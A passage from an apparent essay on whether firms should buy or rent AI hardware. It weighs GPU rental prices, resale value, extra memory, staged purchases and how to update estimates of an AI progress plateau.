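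for the year. That is less than the $2,000 the firm would save only if *q* is above 50%, and at that level buying is already attractive. A lease helps if the leasing company can find a second customer with easier work, or if it underestimates how fast the machine will age.

Short leases on data-centre chips carry the opposite risk, that prices will rise. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that the hourly rent of an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September 2026. During the shortage earlier in the year, customers who held chips without a fixed term refused to give them up even after prices rose, according to SemiAnalysis. A company relying on rentals of a few weeks could have found no chips available. Buyers can now compare the price of flexibility more easily using the B200 rental data described in *Nvidia’s B200 Rental Data Covers Spot and Fixed-Term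 Contracts* (EconoTimes, 2026), which covers immediate use and terms of one and two years.

Chip owners may soon be able to use futures contracts to protect their income from a fall in rents. The exchange company ICE and Ornn plan to offer contracts on H100 and H200 computing time, according to LeoDex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026). Hedging wouldn't necessarily justify buying earlier, though. In Pindyck's factory example, a firm that hedges at a futures price equal to the expected price still gains $300 by building now, but it would do better by waiting.

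Resale value does more to change the decision. If the firm in the example could sell its machine for $2,000 after a year instead of $1,000, it would lose nothing under continued growth, and waiting would have no advantage. If the machine had no resale value, buying now would require a 50% chance of a plateau instead of 33%. But the firm wants to sell when other firms with similar work do. Second-hand prices also fall faster as chips age, according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a project that built a system from 128 used V100s. The project paid $32,000 for the parts, and by March 2026 the same set cost $22,000. A firm that relies on resale should sell early, while others still want the machine.

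Spare memory protects against models that outgrow the machine. Suppose an extra $1,000 of memory might keep the machine useful for a second year if growth continues, which would save $2,000. If the chance of a plateau is one in three, the memory is worth buying only if it has at least a 75% chance of adding that second year under continued growth. In May 2026, doubling a 64 GB machine's memory would have raised the best available score by about one point, so the chance may be below 75% for ordinary office work. It is higher for a firm that works with long documents, which already needs the space for its cache. Extra memory is also worth more in a device whose owner can't choose a smaller model, such as a phone.

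Buying in stages helps mainly because the first machine is usually the busiest. If one machine saves $2,000 a year and a second would save $1,000, the second only breaks even over four years of plateau and loses money otherwise. The firm also learns from the first machine how much staff time upkeep takes, which it can't learn by renting a model from a host. If every machine would save the same amount and the firm would learn nothing from the first, buying half now would just halve the expected gain and the risk.

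### Evidence that should change the decision

A single disappointing model should not change a buyer's estimate of the chance of a plateau much. Suppose a firm puts that chance at 10% and needs 33% before it buys. Its odds have to rise from 1:9 to 1:2, so it needs evidence that is 4.5 times as likely under a plateau as under continued growth. Developers sometimes release disappointing models while AI as a whole keeps improving, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. If a disappointing release from a leading developer has an 80% chance of happening during a plateau and a 40% chance during growth, one such release raises the firm's estimate from 10% to 18%. Two independent ones raise it to 31%, slightly below the 33% it needs.

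A year without improvement at several developers, on tests where scores could still rise, would be much stronger evidence of a plateau. If that has a 90% chance of happening during a plateau and only a 5% chance otherwise, seeing it would raise the estimated probability of a plateau from 10% to 67%. These probabilities are guesses, but a buyer who writes some down in advance is less likely to overreact to a headline.

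The firm with the contracts can decide sooner from its own circumstances than from any forecast. It should reconsider buying if a model that fits on the machine passes the firm's own test, if its rental bill for the same work has stopped falling, or if the machine would be busy for most of the working week. If only the first is true, the firm can rent that model instead.

News about hardware should affect when the firm buys. If memory becomes cheaper, or if Nvidia announces a machine with twice the memory at the same price, waiting becomes more valuable even if nothing has changed in AI. If prices start rising again, waiting becomes less valuable, but the firm still has to check that the purchase would pay for itself.

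Chip owners should watch what customers pay in completed rentals, how many chips are idle, and whether customers still sign contracts for two years or more. Rising rents alongside idle chips would suggest that the published prices are out of date. Falling rents while models keep improving would suggest that the supply of chips is growing, which is a reason to stop buying even for someone certain that AI progress will continue.

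A firm also needs to decide when to stop collecting evidence. Hoppe describes a model by Kevin McCardle in which a firm pays for each new piece of information. The firm should buy once its estimate of the benefit rises above an upper threshold, give up once the estimate falls below a lower one, and keep collecting information only while the estimate is between the two. An office that spends two days of staff time every quarter reviewing a $4,000 purchase will soon have spent more on the reviews than it could gain by making the right choice.
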